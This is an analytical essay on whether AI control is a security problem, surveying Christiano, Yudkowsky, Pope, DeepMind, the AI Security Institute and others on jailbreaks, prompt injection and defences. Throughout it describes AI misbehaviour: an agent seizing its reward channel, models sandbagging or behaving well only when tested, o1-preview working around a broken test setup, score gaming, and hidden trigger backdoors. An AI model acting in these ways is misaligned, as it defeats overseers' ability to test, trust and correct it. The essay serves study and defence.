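Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that control problems are a kind of security problem, not that the two are equivalent. Stealing a copy of a company's AI model is a serious security failure, for example, but the model may have exactly the aims its developer wanted. The word "basically" leaves some room for such exceptions, though theft is a significant part of security.

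The advice about language can be sound even if control problems are not security problems. Someone who finds it far-fetched that machines could have aims may still worry about a chatbot that strangers can persuade to leak data, and the same research might help with both problems.

### What readers objected to

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, hoped the comparison was not so literal, because control may be unachievable if it requires an AI system to behave well on every input an attacker could devise. Christiano answered that he would be happy with a system that resisted attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A much stronger attacker could always get in some other way, such as by breaking the system's physical security.

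Dai did not see how this limit made the problem easier. The two ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure or to find and fix its flaws before an attacker finds them. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best available AI", which seemed very hard to write. And defenders cannot expect to find every flaw that a slightly smarter opponent could find.

Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, in which a red team plays the attacker. Dai replied that a red team finds only the kinds of flaw it is equipped to find. A human judge also has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, and some catastrophes may be too subtle for the judge to recognise.

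Christiano hoped to go further with what he called robustness amplification. Running several copies of a system and following the majority reduces random errors, but it does not help against an input that fools every copy. Christiano therefore wanted a procedure that would make such inputs harder to find each time developers applied it. He conceded that it would never remove vulnerabilities that the learning process itself introduces. An aim that the system learns in training may well be one of these.

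Another reader worried that the security framing might lead researchers to treat the control problems that resemble security problems as the whole set and forget the rest. For example, working out in detail what people value has no close counterpart in practical security, where engineers formulate a few general principles and stop. Christiano replied that a gap between an AI system's values and human values is most likely to cause trouble in a situation that an adversary has designed. He also doubted that detailed knowledge of human values was critical. He thought it mattered more that AI systems act effectively while people keep control over the systems' future behaviour. The reader was sceptical that people could control a very capable system without first giving it completely defined values.

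The most damaging objection was to the prediction that control problems would appear first as security problems. This commenter agreed that many would, but pointed out that an AI system may in effect be able to choose when to fail, which an outside attacker can't do. For example, a system might fail only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders who don't know the password can't trigger the failure, but the system might wait for it. Another system might fail only on an input that would take an impractical amount of computing to construct. The prediction also assumes that AI systems improve gradually. If one became very capable very quickly, its first serious failure might come before any attacker had exposed a smaller one.

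Nobody in the thread answered this objection. The password case is closer to a security problem than the commenter supposed, because people who poison training data try to plant triggers like this. But those attackers know the password. If the trigger arose by accident in training, possibly nobody knows it, and the fifth step of the argument fails.

### Attackers and assumptions

Christiano also wrote that security is the best familiar guide to thinking about control in the right way, and linked this to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for the "security mindset", a phrase that comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) wrote that it does not come naturally to engineers. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, which he first thought of painting on someone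 else's valuables before calling the police.

Several readers protested that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, argued more carefully that engineers usually study failures nobody intends, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent deliberately causes. Cahalan added that listening to the engineer is often better in practice, because natural accidents can be far more common than malicious misuse.

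Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and moved the emphasis away from the opponent. He argued that the most important factor is optimisation, meaning any systematic process that selects for particular outcomes. He asked readers to picture a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. If 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make the program misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing trouble. At a billion random inputs per second, finding a bad one would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A process that searches for bad inputs might find one in an afternoon, even if it isn't a person and doesn't want anything.

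Yudkowsky also distinguished the security mindset from what he called ordinary paranoia. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one at a time. To protect a file of passwords, for example, a programmer might encrypt it, hide the key elsewhere on the computer, then encrypt the key as well. But an intruder who can read the first two hiding places can probably read the others, so adding more keys hardly helps. Someone with the security mindset designs the system so that it doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. The computer stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled form that it can check a login against but that is hard to turn back into the password, so stealing the file does much less damage.

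Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AGI. He had once suggested measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. He replied that a system's safety should not depend on anyone guessing the speed correctly. In his view, the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. He also thought it should use only methods that an operator has approved, because a list of forbidden methods will omit any that its writers didn't think of.

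In 2022 a pseudonymous author who had spent more than twenty years attacking and defending computer systems published similar lessons from ordinary software for alignment researchers. One was that security never comes about by accident, so a system that nobody designed to resist a particular failure will probably fail that way. Another was that lists of forbidden inputs are worth making but nobody should rely on them. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, valued it for describing how people had responded to security problems as well as the technical challenges. The post is useful testimony about ordinary software and the organisations that build it, but experience with such software cannot settle whether the lessons hold for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

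Worst-case thinking also has drawbacks. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), Schneier warned that it brings "a certain blindness". At a conference where other experts had described their nightmare scenarios, he said his was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. Yudkowsky's rule about removing assumptions partly avoids this problem, because if a design is easy to change, people can change it without arguing about how likely the nightmare is. If the change is hard, they still have to consider the likelihood.

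### An agent that seizes its own reward

The clearest case for applying this mindset to AI involves no attacker. It comes from *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The case concerns AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a generally intelligent agent. AIXI is exactly defined, but nobody can build it because it requires unlimited computing power. It receives a numerical reward through a channel and chooses the actions that will maximise the total. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the channel and so train it to do what they wanted.

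Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, noticed that the agent could get more reward by seizing the reward channel from its creators. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and that honest work earns 0.7 on average, so the agent can expect 700 over 1,000 steps. It could instead spend the first 100 steps trying to seize the channel, earning nothing during that time. If it succeeds, it can give itself 1 in each of the remaining 900 steps, and if it fails, its creators switch it off and it gets nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward is 900p, so the agent will try if p exceeds about 78%.

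A guard on the channel lowers p, and the agent goes back to honest work. But the agent still prefers to control the channel, and p rises again if the agent becomes more capable or the guard becomes careless. The weakness is in the agent's goal, and the takeover is not a malfunction, because the agent is designed to act this way whenever doing so serves its goal better than honest work.

What this case has in common with cryptography is a logical structure. A bridge builder needs to find some design d that stands up. A cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack a that an opponent can think of:

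∃d ∀a: d withstands a

A goal for a powerful optimiser must meet a similar "for all" condition. It is safe only if everything else the system could do would score no higher than the behaviour the designer has in mind. People easily overlook the alternatives. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that a drive to compress its sensory data better would lead an AI system to do science and create art. The system would score far higher by having something show it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

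Yudkowsky's position is nevertheless a claim about method. The Arbital article describes the AI safety mindset as "not identical" to the security mindset, because if everything goes well the AI system is not an adversary. It also includes a rule to avoid ever facing an adversary more intelligent than people, which has no strong counterpart in computer security. AI developers can at least try not to build a system with the goal of defeating them, whereas a bank cannot choose to have no thieves. The first line of defence should therefore be a system without harmful goals, with confinement as a possible backup. Yampolskiy and Fox had set the same priorities in 2012.

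One reader thought the article conflated two problems. In the first, designers ask for X, get X, and regret it, as with AIXI. In the second, they train a system for X and get one with a different goal, Y. The reader accepted that conservative thinking about optimisation helps with the first problem, but saw no argument that the second resembles a security problem. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced system with goal Y may pretend that its goal is X. Designers could then remove every difference they can see between X and Y and still miss some, just as cryptographers can fix every flaw they know about and still miss others.

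The same reader argued that some approaches to alignment would fail because they made AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, and others because of flaws that only a security expert would worry about. Work on one kind of failure takes time from work on the other. The reader preferred to find workable approaches first and make them secure later, and guessed that this would also have been sensible in the early days of cryptography. This plan depends on being able to repair early mistakes, so it matters whether designers get only one chance.

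### The case that nobody is attacking

In March 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope also challenged the method claim, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope (2023) took the security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research will be hard or valuable. He saw no reason to expect this, because most fields are unlike computer security and machine learning is strange even compared with other fields.

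His examples are all changes that would break a conventional system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or opens a serious security hole. They can record how a model's internal numbers change as it learns a task, then add that change to another copy to give it the skill or subtract it to weaken the skill. They can join parts of different models without retraining. Doubling a model's size usually works fine, and larger models tend to be more robust, while a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size may explode.

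The more important part of the objection is that attackers adapt. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and find ways round it. By contrast, Pope considers an alignment technique that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process, including gradient descent (the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score), adapts to defeat it.

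Pope accepts that systems in use face attackers, such as users who jailbreak chatbots, but he stresses that the pressure comes from those users and that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. He also accepts that a badly misaligned AI system would be an adversary. But he argues that such a system would exist only if alignment had already failed, and that a possible future failure cannot interfere with today's attempts to prevent it. He concludes that research on giving systems good values need not prepare for an enemy at every step.

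Pope also does not think good values require perfect resistance to manipulation. Pain, hunger or exhaustion could make almost any decent person act badly, but people do not conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks the test is whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid situations that would corrupt it. He adds that the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children, the one familiar case of giving values to a general intelligence.

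In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against the identity claim by quoting Christiano's definition of an aligned assistant as one that is trying its hardest to do what its operator wants. Such an assistant does not have to be perfect, so by that definition a chatbot that falls for a jailbreak may be aligned but gullible. Belrose also argued that too much resistance to manipulation could damage alignment. Her example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming them and called the user a potential threat.

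If that is right, fixing a security problem can create a control problem, much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think better alignment can make misuse easier. But one conversation is weak evidence for the general rule, and developers can secure a chatbot without making it hostile.

Belrose gave a further reason to expect no hidden enemy. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent uses this access, and she thought gradient descent was almost impossible to trick. If a system were secretly planning murder, training would probably discourage the planning, because gradient descent favours simple solutions and secret plots do nothing to improve the system's ratings from people. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because ratings can't distinguish a system with a secret aim from one without it if both would behave identically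 throughout training. Only the preference for simple solutions could then separate them, and one critic of a later essay by Pope and Belrose doubted that anyone understood such preferences well enough to rely on them.

That essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic but welcomed the essay as a substantive contribution.

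### Pressure without an attacker

Pope's examples of robustness mostly concern how well a model performs. A language model with two layers swapped may still predict text almost as well as before, but that is an average over many inputs, and the swap could have changed the model's behaviour on a few dangerous ones. One reader made the same complaint about the rocket comparison. Yudkowsky had used it to illustrate how hard it is to aim a system, and a rocket will still miss the moon if someone doubles the thrust in a random manoeuvre. The examples show that machine learning systems are less brittle than most software, but they give little evidence about whether a system's aims are equally tolerant of mistakes.

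The 99% figure is also ambiguous. If the technique fails in one training run out of a hundred, developers might discard the bad result, provided they can recognise it. If every run produces a system that behaves well in 99% of situations, users who want to cause trouble will look for the other 1%, and any optimisation process that scores better there may also move towards it.

Commenters on Pope's post questioned his claim that nothing in training is an opponent. One described computer security as the study of systems that think back, and found it odd to say that alignment involves no such system when its subject is AI. Pope answered that the laws governing how training works do not think back, although a misaligned AI system would. The commenter accepted this, and both agreed that the security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned system exists. They still disagreed about how easy it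 is to create one by accident. The commenter thought that most combinations of a scoring rule and training data would produce a misaligned system, so developers need the security mindset when they choose them. Pope thought that developers had already made enormous progress in getting models to generalise as intended from imperfect instructions.

The commenter replied to the point about parenting that anyone with small children should think about childproofing. Parents do lock cupboards, because a curious child will try every door. But the commenter conceded that a lock does not give the child good values, which was what Pope had been discussing.

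Yudkowsky's point that optimisation can have the same effect as an adversary provides a better answer to Pope. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, examines alignment methods that use one AI system to train or check another. Developers often cannot rate every answer themselves, so a helper model learns to predict their ratings and then scores the main model's answers. Training pushes the main model towards whatever the helper scores highly, including bad answers that the helper overrates. This can happen without an outside attacker or any intent to deceive on the main model's part.

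FAR AI rated a range of popular alignment approaches by how able and how inclined the main system would be to exploit its helper. It rated many as high risk and none as free of risk. These ratings were subjective judgements, but the mechanism alone qualifies Pope's argument. Unlike human attackers, gradient descent does not adapt to a technique from one project to the next. But within a single training run, it adapts the main model to the helper's flaws, so a helper that was right 99% of the time before training may be right much less often about the answers the main model learns to give.

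This pressure is still milder than a human attack because developers can decide how long it lasts, stop it when the scores and their own spot checks start to diverge, and retrain the helper on the errors they find. Pope was also describing the chatbots of early 2023. The agents that broke into outside companies' computers in 2026 make it harder to assume that adversarial pressure comes only from users.

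Yudkowsky responded briefly. He called Pope's post "kinda long", asked for its strongest point, and said that critics should engage with his written arguments instead of a podcast for a lay audience. The complaint that he relies on comparisons has persisted. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that his book with Nate Soares offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering claims that their own work will destroy the world, but their criticism applies to much of the writing on the security mindset. The AIXI example is an exception, because its conclusion follows from the definition of the agent.

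### How much of the claim survives

Christiano's claim that control problems and security problems are the same is too strong. Theft of a model is a security problem but not a control problem, and a system that fails only on an unknown trigger is a control problem even though an attacker may never expose it. A narrower claim holds, and even Pope accepts it: once a capable system has an aim that its developers did not want, they face an adversary, and containing the system is a security problem. How much of AI safety this narrower claim covers depends on how often training produces such systems, which neither side could show in 2023.

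Security specialists do not necessarily treat AI safety and security as the same problem. Rescorla (2026), a longtime internet security engineer, writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them, and makes the separate point that attackers can construct inputs to get specific results.

The method claim is stronger, at least when the method is to look for the worst thing a scoring rule would reward. This method reveals the flaw in AIXI and in Schmidhuber's proposal, and it suits any training process that searches hard for high scores. It is less useful for predicting how a trained model will generalise. Pope is right that machine learning results are better evidence for that than intuitions from cryptography.

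The rest of computer security also probably transfers less well than its mindset. Buck Shlegeris, who designs safeguards against misaligned AI systems, argued in 2024 that the field mainly studies systems whose parts people understand individually but which fail because those parts interact in unexpected ways. In an SQL injection, for instance, a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database executes part of the text. A large AI model has few such parts, and people understand them far less well. Shlegeris added that theoretical security depends on mathematical guarantees that are almost never available for AI, and that practitioners have no unified method for judging whether a system is secure, apart from hiring people to attack it.

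## From 2023: what carried over from security to language models, and what did not

Paying people to attack a system is a crude way to judge its security, but it suited chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of strangers could type anything into a language model, and some tried to get answers its developer had forbidden. Chatbot companies therefore faced real adversaries, whereas Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky had mostly had to imagine theirs. Bloggers kept lists of the tricks that worked.

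Refusals are easy to get round because models learn them from a limited set of examples. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model usually learns to refuse similar requests, but nothing guarantees that it will recognise a harmful request in a form the examples did not cover.

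Companies responded with the ordinary tools of security. Google DeepMind's procedure against misuse, as Shah and colleagues describe it, starts with a threat model of who might want to cause severe harm and which abilities they would need from an AI system. Testers then check whether the model has those abilities. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits the riskiest abilities to vetted customers and guards the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. A red team then tries to get past these safeguards. A real attacker might spend far more time than the red team can, so the company may tell the team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen them for the test.

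A company can do all this without believing that AI safety and security are the same subject, so this is the method claim put into practice. It also let researchers study the failures of safeguards that people attacked every day, which they could not do in 2016.

### Lessons from older attacks

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that AI developers were patching one jailbreak at a time. They predicted from the history of cybersecurity that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. The paper argues by analogy and includes a few trial prompts but no systematic experiment. Its six lessons from security cover attacks on models, loss of control and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

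Their most detailed comparison is with memory safety. Suppose a program in the language C sets aside space for 100 numbers and stores another value directly after them. C does not check whether the program stays within that space, so an instruction to write a 101st number overwrites the other value. An attacker who supplies the numbers can change a value that only the programmer was meant to control, and can often then take over the computer. Williams-King and colleagues say that errors of this general kind account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Decades of defences for C have not ended the problem. Programmers can avoid it only by proving their code correct, which is extremely laborious, or by using a language such as Rust or Go, which prevents most of these errors.

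Chatbots have a similar weakness. The developer writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, and the software adds the user's message after them. The model receives both as one string of text, with no firm boundary between them. According to the paper, one short phrase was enough to override the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. The dates come from an encyclopaedia of internet memes and a news story about OpenAI's fix, so they are better evidence of how long people knew the trick than of how reliably it worked.

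Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers should strictly separate instructions from data, as secure software does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that they can. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025, warns that the comparison with older injection attacks is dangerous if it leads people to expect the same fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Developers can train it to give some instructions priority, or mark which passages are data, but it may still follow the wrong instructions, and David C thinks developers may never fully fix the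 problem.

The alternative is to limit what a deceived model can do. One simple rule is that a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the agent in the planted-page example would lose its permission to delete customer records as soon as it started reading the page. The hidden instruction might still fool the model, but it couldn't delete the records. The rule can also block legitimate work, since an agent that answers customers' emails often needs to change their records too. And the rule would not have helped with the vague instruction, which came from a manager who was entitled to delete accounts.

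The memory-safety comparison therefore explains the weakness better than it helps to fix it. Williams-King and colleagues' broader advice, to change the environment instead of fighting an endless series of attacks, is sounder, provided that the environment includes the ordinary software around the model.

Their other two lessons about attacks concern cost and timing. Defenders cannot stay ahead if new attacks cost much less than new defences, and research on image-recognition systems had produced some 9,000 papers but no lasting defence. Security added late also tends to leave gaps. Internet routing was not designed to resist attack, and replacing it now would be very expensive, so engineers have had to put secure layers on top. Fine-tuning likewise adds refusals to a model that has already learned nearly everything else.

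The paper also compares reward hacking to internet routing. The networks that make up the internet announce which addresses they can reach, and traffic takes the shortest announced route. The basic system does not check these announcements, so a network can claim a very short route to addresses it does not own and receive traffic meant for others. Williams-King and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview model, which had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden text. When the practice computer failed to start, the model searched the network, found the service that ran the test machines and used it to start the computer.

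This is probably the weakest of the comparisons. A network that announces a false route misstates a fact, and cryptography makes such announcements much harder to forge, but a model can game its score without misstating anything. In the example of the learned aim, the number of unresolved complaints really did fall. The company could have caught the deletions by phoning a sample of customers, but someone would first have needed to realise that the number could fall for the wrong reason. The problem has also persisted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

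For loss of control, the paper draws a comparison with malware. Analysts run suspicious programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can pause and inspect. Malware authors have learned to write programs that check for signs of simulation, such as an unusually small hard disk, and behave harmlessly if they find any. A capable AI system might likewise behave well whenever it recognised a test. Later evidence makes this comparison more plausible. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an agent in a closed test environment that identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. Such an agent may not behave differently as a result, but testers can no longer assume that it doesn't know where it is.

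The last lesson is that engineers need formal methods, meaning mathematical proof or something close to it, wherever failure would be catastrophic. Williams-King and colleagues contrast ordinary professional software, which has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, with a 400,000-line NASA program that had about 0.01. At those rates, the NASA program would contain about four bugs instead of at least 6,000. This cost some $30 million a year. But the program was for the space shuttle, and its programmers were mainly guarding against their own mistakes, so the example belongs more to safety engineering than to cybersecurity.

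The paper mainly recommends designing AI systems with guarantees from the beginning. A theorem stays true however intelligent the system it describes, and a simple program can check a proof that a much more complicated one has found. An AI system might therefore have to prove that an action is harmless before taking it. But someone has to define "harmless" mathematically, a difficulty Russell and colleagues had described ten years earlier. Williams-King and colleagues concede that human intentions are hard to formalise. They point to work on systems that estimate the probability of harm and act cautiously when unsure, but this approach gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

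### How long the safeguards last

In one sense, the forecast that attackers would keep winning held up. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers systems released up to October of that year. The institute's red team had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

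But attacks had become harder, at least in some areas. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a working attack on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute linked such progress to extra layers of defence, including separate models that monitor conversations as they happen, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. By Williams-King and colleagues' lesson about relative costs, this was progress, even though the expert still found an attack on the later system.

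The factor of 40 may not apply more widely, because it comes from one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. Part of the gap arises because the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the expert had to invent the seven-hour one. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. Hours of expert work may also be a poor measure in future, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

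More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard ability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and the developer's effort seemed to matter much more. This supports the method claim, because it suggests that companies have to work on resistance separately from capability, as they do with ordinary software.

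Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any monitoring. The usual security routine is to find a flaw and send out a patch, but the developer cannot patch copies that other people hold.

The routine is incomplete even for models that companies run themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute supported bug bounties, through which OpenAI and Anthropic reward people who report ways round their safeguards. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak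 Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. If so, Pistono and Yampolskiy's worry about revealing flaws that nobody can repair applies less to hosted chatbots than to open-weight models.

### Train the model well, then plan for failure

Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

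The first line of defence against misalignment is training. Developers need to judge a model's behaviour accurately even on tasks too hard for people to check alone, so they use other AI systems to help, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. They train the model on these judgements and look for situations where it needs more of them. The second line of defence, which treats the model as an untrusted insider, is there in case training fails.

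The two lines of defence can interfere with each other. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers respond to misbehaviour by training the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The developers would then lose a working monitor without gaining a better model. A bank's cameras do not create this problem in the same way, because the bank does not also train the burglars it is watching for.

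This division is a substantial concession to people who see AI safety as a security problem. Misuse falls almost entirely under security, and developers are expected to prepare for a hostile model before they have any proof that theirs is hostile. Pope had thought such preparation unnecessary for research on giving systems good values.

Shah and colleagues also concede something to Pope, since they put the work of giving a model good aims first and take most of the methods for it from machine learning. They do not try to defend against an arbitrarily capable system. They assume that AI abilities will not jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research, so developers can test their methods on each generation and correct them before the next. This leaves little room for Yampolskiy's warning that designers get only one chance. Shah and colleagues accept that if a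 single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem.

The second line of defence is useful beyond misalignment. According to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that an agent will misbehave, with or without an attacker, and to limit the damage. A limit of 50 deletions a day would have saved most of the 4,000 customer records whether the cause was a planted page, a vague instruction or a learned aim. With a learned aim, though, the limit might only have delayed the loss.

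### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose putting most defences further from the model. They would treat AI risks much as cybersecurity treats its own, by assuming that criminals will have good tools and strengthening their likely targets.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The criminal might use an AI model to collect public information about the employee and write a persuasive message. Both tasks have innocent uses, and the model cannot determine whether the message is for marketing or fraud. Judging the request properly would require a great deal of information about the user, and giving the model all that information would violate least privilege, the security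 principle that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect refusals to remain a brittle defence against misuse. They would rather improve email filters, browser protections and staff training, which already work against human criminals.

They also want defenders to have powerful models. A model that refuses to look for software flaws does little to help a company repair its own products, while a determined attacker can train another model. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier likewise praised the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for recommending AI in every part of cyber-defence, and he wanted the same approach to every risk that AI increases.

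The AI Security Institute's measurements are consistent with this argument. Safeguards improved most against biological misuse, and the institute suggests that developers can more easily block requests that have few innocent uses. Requests for persuasive emails have many innocent uses, so refusals may help a lot in a few dangerous areas and very little against everyday crime. The institute also values imperfect safeguards because they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. That would give other people longer to build the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

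Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment, where it is less convincing. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements settled the question. They also doubt that anyone would give real power to a system that took orders too literally. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would be taken out of service long before it could threaten anyone.

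Such a trial period catches systems that behave badly while people are watching, but it is much less useful against a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders have advantages, such as having their own AI tools and being able to examine a model's internal workings.

So far the evidence for those advantages is mixed. The AI Security Institute tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. Detectors that examined the internal activity of small models worked well, but they became less accurate with a larger model and a more complicated task, as did monitors that read only what the model wrote. Researchers had told the models in these experiments to sandbag, and by late 2025 the institute had not detected any model sandbagging without being told to.

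### Guarding the company or the model

Some AI security has little to do with how a model behaves. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo (2025) joined Dan Lahav, the head of a security company, in arguing that AI developers need protection from attackers as powerful as nation states. Other safeguards depend on this protection, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its monitoring and train away its refusals.

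Some security practitioners accept this but think it has displaced the more basic question of whether the models themselves are secure. A company with perfect internal security can still release a model that a stranger can manipulate through a web page, and that internal security doesn't protect a hospital that uses the model. Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software. A software company can often stop a data leak by changing a few lines of code, but if a model reveals private data from its training, the developer may have to retrain it or accept the risk.

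Harriet Farlow worked in Australia's signals intelligence agency before founding an AI security company. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, she worries that once governments treat AI as a national security asset, they will care more about keeping ahead of rivals than about making systems trustworthy. Her example is the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when governments wanted special access to encrypted messages so they could wiretap suspects. That access would also have given criminals a weakness to exploit.

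It is hard to show that one kind of security has displaced the other. Piao and colleagues' survey suggests that many companies neglect the security of their AI products, but the reason could be inexperience or cost. A developer with enough staff can also protect its weights and defend its models against manipulation at the same time.

Farlow's account of the cybersecurity profession challenges the institutional claim more directly. She finds that most security professionals think of AI security as protecting their organisations from outside attackers, data breaches and trouble with regulators. They leave out misaligned systems and loss of control because their employers don't pay them to work on those problems. This is one practitioner's experience, drawn partly from people who had paid for her company's course, and she reports that many left the course alarmed about AI safety. But it suggests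 that a government cannot hand AI safety to cybersecurity professionals and expect them to cover all of it without further training. Black Hat MEA's speaker profile *Harriet Farlow* also lists a talk in which she reverses the usual slogan and calls cybersecurity a subset of AI security.

### Accidents without an attacker

Systems safety engineers, who work on hazardous technology such as aircraft and nuclear plants, object that most accidents have no attacker, so AI safety should learn mainly from their discipline. Many serious accidents happen without a broken part, when several people and machines each do something that looks reasonable but the combination is disastrous. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is therefore a property of a whole system, not of its components.

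The vague instruction led to an accident of this kind. The manager used a phrase any colleague would have understood, and the agent followed one possible reading of it. The database accepted the command because the agent had permission to delete records. Perhaps nobody had added a confirmation step because the clerk who used to do the job always knew which accounts were closed. A security team looking for intruders could easily miss all this. A safety engineer would ask why one ambiguous sentence could destroy 4,000 records, and might make deletions reversible for a month.

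These engineers rely heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Independent experts challenge the argument, and engineers check whether it still holds once the system is in service. The engineers would also expect an AI company to decide in advance who can halt a release and how much uncertainty is tolerable, and a red team's failure to break a model doesn't settle either question.

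In practice the two disciplines overlap. Safety engineers who write requirements for autonomous machines have learned to ask how a machine might follow an order in the narrowest and least convenient way, which is very close to the security mindset. The safety case has also reached AI. In August 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed then. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. One is an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. The other uses the results of red teaming, a security test, as evidence that the model's safeguards are strong enough.

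The disagreement is sharper over the risks Shah and colleagues leave out. They exclude mistakes because standard precautions have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though by "severe" they mean significant harm to humanity as a whole. They exclude structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to create. A systems safety engineer could reply that disasters usually come from interactions in which nobody is clearly at fault, and that a developer who studies only misuse and misalignment will miss those interactions.

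Systems safety has more trouble with an AI's learned aim. Its methods allow for parts that fail, operators who misunderstand and managers who cut corners, but an AI agent, unlike a valve, might work better when an inspector is watching. Engineers writing a safety case for such an agent would have to ask whether it had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. In case it had, they would need the access limits and monitoring that DeepMind took from computer security.

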